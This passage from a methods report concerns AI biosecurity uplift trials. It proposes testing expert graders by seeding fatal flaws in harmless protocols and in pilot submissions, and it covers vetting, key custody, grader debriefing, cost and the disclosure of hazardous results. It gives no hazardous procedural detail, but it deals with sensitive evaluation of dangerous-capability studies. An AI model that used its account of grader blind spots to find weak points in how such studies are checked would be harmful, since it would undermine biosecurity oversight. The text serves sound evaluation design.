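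1. The graders catch a share *d* of the fatal flaws seeded in harmless documents.
2. Catching flaws in the hazardous plans takes the same skills.
3. The graders are equally motivated with both.
4. The hazardous plans contain the same kinds of flaw, in similar proportions.
5. The graders are equally familiar with both procedures.
6. Therefore, they catch about a share *d* of the fatal flaws in the hazardous plans.

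The objection to the premise about skills is that a biologist can excel at routine laboratory work but lack the specialized knowledge that the hazardous procedure requires. Some of that knowledge is tacit, learned by doing the work and seldom written down. Experimenters can check whether a grader's skill transfers by testing her on several different harmless procedures. If her detection rate is about the same on all of them, she probably relies on general skill that will carry over. If it ranges from 30% to 90%, experimenters can't assume that it will be 60% on the hazardous plan.

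Graders could be more or less motivated when the material is hazardous than when it is harmless. They may read a dangerous plan more attentively because the verdict matters. They may also fail doubtful steps because they don't want to say that a novice could do harm, or pass them because they fear underestimating a threat. These habits change the threshold for calling a step flawed as well as the effort graders make, so the false-alarm rate measured on harmless material may not carry over either. Experimenters can't hide harmless documents among hazardous ones, because graders can tell them apart by subject.

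Hazardous plans probably also contain a different mix of flaws from ordinary protocols. Published accounts of a dangerous procedure may leave out sensitive steps, and a model with safeguards may refuse to supply them. Participants' plans would then have more omissions, which can be harder to catch. Experimenters can count the flaws in earlier submissions under broad headings, such as omission, contradiction and wrong quantity, and seed the harmless documents in the same proportions. These headings reveal little sensitive detail, but they are too broad to guarantee that the seeded flaws match the real ones.

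The premise about familiarity is the least plausible. Many graders will have carried out the harmless procedure themselves, but few will have done the hazardous one. In the code review experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers found a familiar vulnerability three times as often as an unfamiliar one. Choosing harmless protocols that the graders know only from reading would make the comparison fairer.

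All of these objections except the one about motivation suggest that graders do better on harmless documents than on hazardous ones. A bad result on harmless documents is therefore better evidence about hazardous ones than a good result is. Graders who miss half of the fatal flaws in a routine protocol would probably miss at least half in a procedure they have never performed, but graders who catch 90% could still catch a much smaller share in the hazardous plans.

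### A protocol for a study of 28 submissions

The Mythos Preview trial collected 28 protocols from human participants. Suppose a developer runs a study of that size with four graders, two per submission, and a gated rubric. The table shows a feasible test that combines worsened submissions with harmless protocols.

| Documents | Number | Read by each grader |
|---|---|---|
| The study's own submissions | 28 | 14 |
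| Pilot submissions with one added flaw | 8 | 4 |
| Pilot submissions with trivial edits only | 4 | 2 |
| Harmless protocols with one fatal flaw | 16 | 8 |
| Sound harmless protocols | 8 | 4 |

The pilot submissions come from a small trial run of the study. Several practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed recommend a pilot anyway, to find problems with the task. Graders receive the 12 pilot submissions and the 28 real ones mixed in random order and in the same format. They assess the 24 harmless protocols in a separate session, with a rubric of similar length.

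#### Writing and vetting the seeds

A specialist who already has access to the submissions writes the added flaws, so that nobody gains access just for the test. She uses only pilot submissions with several natural fatal flaws, so that no altered plan is close to working, and makes one altered version of each. Flaws that no gate covers go only into the harmless protocols, because in the hazardous ones they might reveal requirements that the rubric's writers left out on purpose, as happened with the Beam rubric.

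Two other specialists vet the flaws. The rubric's writers are a sensible choice because they know the procedure and already have access. They can use the two-stage review from *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of whether AI models notice flaws planted in designs for machine-learning experiments. Its reviewers saw the original and altered designs side by side, without labels, and chose the sounder one or answered "unclear". They then learned what the flaw was and judged it valid, ambiguous or invalid. Choosing before learning the flaw keeps vetters from calling a passage wrong only because they were told it was. The developer keeps a flaw only if both vetters choose correctly and call it valid. The vetters also mark which gates in the pilot submissions are sound, without writing down why.

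#### Holding the key

With a gated rubric, the working key for the hazardous documents can be very short, because an analyst needs only a document number and a gate number to score the test, such as "document 17, gate 9". That entry contains no correction, and an outsider could learn almost nothing from it. In case of a dispute, a custodian who neither grades nor analyses the study keeps the wording of each change separately, on a machine with no network connection. The harmless protocols can have full keys with explanations.

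The short key is enough for scoring gate verdicts, but not for checking whether a grader had the right reason for marking the gate as failed. The developer can study graders' reasons on the harmless protocols, where written comments are safe.

#### Grading and analysis

Before grading starts, the graders agree to a general notice that some documents are tests. The developer also fixes the analysis plan, including how to combine two graders' verdicts and what to do if the graders perform badly. A seeded flaw counts as caught if the grader marks its gate as failed, and a false alarm is a fail on a gate that the vetters marked as sound. The developer might commit to reporting a range of corrected results instead of one mean if the panel catches fewer than half of the harmless flaws.

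Hong and colleagues publicly registered their statistical analysis plan after their study had started but before anyone knew which participants were in which arm. A developer that can't publish its plan could file it with a government AI institute. McCaslin and colleagues accept registration with a credible third party as an alternative to public registration.

When all the grades are in, the custodian locks them and gives the analysts the list of test documents. The analysts remove all 12 pilot submissions before comparing the arms, because the eight worsened ones would make whichever arm they were assigned to look worse, and the other four came from people outside the study. The analysts then calculate the detection and false-alarm rates separately for the hazardous and harmless documents.

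#### Debriefing and destruction

Experimenters would normally show each grader the flaws she missed and explain them. That works for harmless protocols, but for hazardous ones the explanation would teach her the correct version of a step she had just shown she didn't know. In that case, she should learn which documents were tests and how many flaws she caught, but not what the flaws were.

An independent reviewer with the right clearance then inspects the altered submissions, the vetting records and the scores. The custodian then destroys the altered submissions and the record of the changes, and the developer keeps only the verdicts and the number of each seeded gate. If the custodian destroyed this material before the inspection, outsiders could not check whether the seeded flaws were fair.

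### Cost, scarce experts and recognition

If graders took 110 minutes per document, the average for the *BMJ* reviewers, each would spend about 59 hours on this test and the study together, compared with about 26 hours on the study alone. The developer would need eight people, including the writer, the two vetters and the custodian, whereas Reflection AI had one expert apply the rubric.

The result would still be imprecise. If the panel's detection rate is around 60% and two graders' verdicts on the same flaw correlate at 0.3, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points for the 16 harmless flaws and 27 for the eight hazardous ones. That is precise enough to identify a panel that misses most fatal flaws, but not to correct each arm separately or rank the graders.

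Large studies could run the test with proportionally less extra work. In Amazon's study, 67 experts assessed about 700 plans at least four times each, or more than 40 assessments per expert. Giving each expert four test plans as well would have increased the work by less than 10% and produced over 250 verdicts on seeded flaws. Gupta and colleagues describe the cost of experts as a significant constraint even without such a test. They suggest having AI systems rate plans first, which would need its own seeded-error test.

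A developer with a small study can cut costs by running the harmless part once and relying on the result for several trials with the same graders over the next few months. It can also share harmless protocols with other developers, since these take the most work to prepare and the least care to store. If it can do nothing more, it would still learn more about its graders' accuracy from 16 seeded harmless protocols than from a kappa.

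Few people specialize in a dangerous procedure, so the same graders may serve in several trials. A grader may remember a pilot submission from an earlier study, or recognize a colleague's published protocol and notice what has changed. Experimenters can therefore reuse a set of seeded errors only a few times, especially once they have debriefed the graders. They can ask graders afterwards whether they had seen any of the documents before, and exclude their grades for those documents. They should keep the grades for documents that a grader only suspected of being tests, because finding the planted flaw may be what made her suspicious.

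### What to publish and what to withhold

Detection and false-alarm rates contain no information about how to make a weapon, so a study can safely publish them with their intervals, separately for harmless and hazardous documents. It can also publish the number and qualifications of its graders, how many seeded and clean documents each one read, who wrote and vetted the flaws, the scoring rule, and the uplift result before and after correction. It can describe the flaws under broad headings such as omission or contradiction. Once it no longer needs the harmless protocols for testing, it can release them with their keys so that other researchers can judge how hard the flaws were to detect.

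The altered submissions, the wording of the changes, the graders' comments on hazardous plans and the results for individual hazardous gates should stay private. A malicious reader could use a table of the steps most participants got wrong to see where to look for help, and a table of the flaws experts overlooked to see which mistakes to check for. With only eight seeded gates, even a breakdown by type of flaw might identify particular steps, so the study should list the types without a detection rate for each.

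McCaslin and colleagues describe how a developer can withhold details without asking readers to take everything on trust. The developer gives the sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in its report. For a grading test, the body could confirm that the seeded flaws were real, that the graders had no access to the key, and that the published rates match the records.

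Someone also has to decide what is too sensitive to publish. For Hong and colleagues, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publication and authorized it. Two of the study's funders each had a representative on the board. A developer cares more than most funders about how its own results look, and it could use "information hazard" as an excuse to leave out an embarrassing detection rate. The outside body should therefore see the rates before the developer decides whether to publish them, and be free to say publicly that a test took place.
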